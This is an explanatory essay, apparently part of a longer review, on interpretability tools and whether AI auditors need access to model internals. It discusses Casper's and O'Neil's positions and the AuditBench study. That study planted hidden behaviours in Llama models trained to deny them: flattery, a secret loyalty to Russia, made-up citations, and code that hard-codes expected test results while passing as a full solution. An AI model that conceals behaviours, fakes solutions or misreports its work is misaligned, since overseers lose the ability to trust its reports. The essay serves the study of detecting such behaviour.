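In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team changed its priorities partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

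One such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, and they have released the code and a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model.

A tool like this could save a researcher a lot of searching. If it returned words such as "list" and "names" just before GPT-OSS 120B listed the trains, the activations that produced those words would be an obvious candidate for the cause of the list. The researcher would still have to alter those activations to test whether they caused it.

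Some researchers still pursue fuller explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, finding candidate states will become easier, but choosing between explanations may not. The XOR network was hard to explain even though it had only six hidden units, because researchers could interpret them in too many ways.

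### Do auditors need to look inside?

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit can't be rigorous with black-box access alone. A system might pass statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning, and its explanations of its own decisions are often unreliable. With white-box access, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make the system fail, train it further to expose hidden abilities, and study its internal representations. They can also trace a fault to particular components, which helps developers repair it.

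Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She agrees that outputs don't show where a system went wrong, but says audits are "supposed to decide whether something is going wrong" and that finding the cause is up to the people who fix it. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't mind what its underlying reasoning looks like.

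Much of the disagreement is about what an audit is for. O'Neil wants to know whether a system is harming people, while Casper and colleagues also want to know why it fails and how it might fail in future. They also have different systems in mind. O'Neil uses all the historical data she can get to see how a system has treated people. That works well for an algorithm that has already made thousands of medical decisions, but a new language model has no such record before its release. A shortcut can also work on every recorded case and fail on new ones, as a list of trains does.

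Casper and colleagues' example of what internals could add is a test that would usually be inconclusive. They consider a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. They argue that if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against tailoring than any set of examples. But a language model will usually represent what the user has just said, because it needs that information to hold a conversation, so the classifier would succeed even if the model's answers were impartial. To find out whether the information affects the answers, an auditor would have to alter it.

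*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that some contexts call for more. For shortcuts, the right level of access depends on the question. A company can find out whether a model's rules work on new trains by testing them on some, but a developer who wants to know whether one repair will remove a shortcut from many tasks has more reason to examine the model's internals.

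Developers can give outsiders greater access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box analyses through a restricted interface or work at the developer's offices. Either arrangement could let outsiders run the listing experiment on OpenAI's closed models.

### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

The best evidence on which tools help auditors find hidden behaviours favours black-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and made-up citations, across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

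The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The tool is black-box, but a tester needs an interface that allows plain-text continuation.

White-box tools did worse, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit but lowering it on those with stronger training against confession. A tool that altered activations to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

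These results suggest that internal access does not automatically make problems easier to find. They weaken Casper and colleagues' broader case less, because the benchmark did not test some of the methods they recommend, such as further training. The investigator was also a small model that often used its tools badly, and a stronger model might use them more effectively. However, the researchers planted the behaviours through narrow extra training, which may make them easier to see in a model's internals than behaviours that arise naturally.

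*AuditBench* measures only whether an investigator can name a behaviour. Black-box tools suit this task because a behaviour shows up in outputs once someone finds the right prompt. Explaining the mechanism is a different task, in which the researcher already knows the behaviour and looks for its cause. Helff and colleagues found the lists of trains from outputs alone but could not determine whether an explicit strategy produced them. Black-box tools can therefore be the best way to find shortcuts, even though researchers need internal access to explain them.

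One of the planted behaviours closely resembles the lists of trains. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that stores the expected test results and presents it as a complete solution. One white-box tool found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator didn't use this clue and asked general questions about puzzles and code. Giving the model an impossible problem and reading its code would have exposed the behaviour. To learn whether the model had one strategy for faking solutions or a separate habit for each kind of problem, Sheshadri and colleagues would have had to alter those features and check whether the faking stopped.
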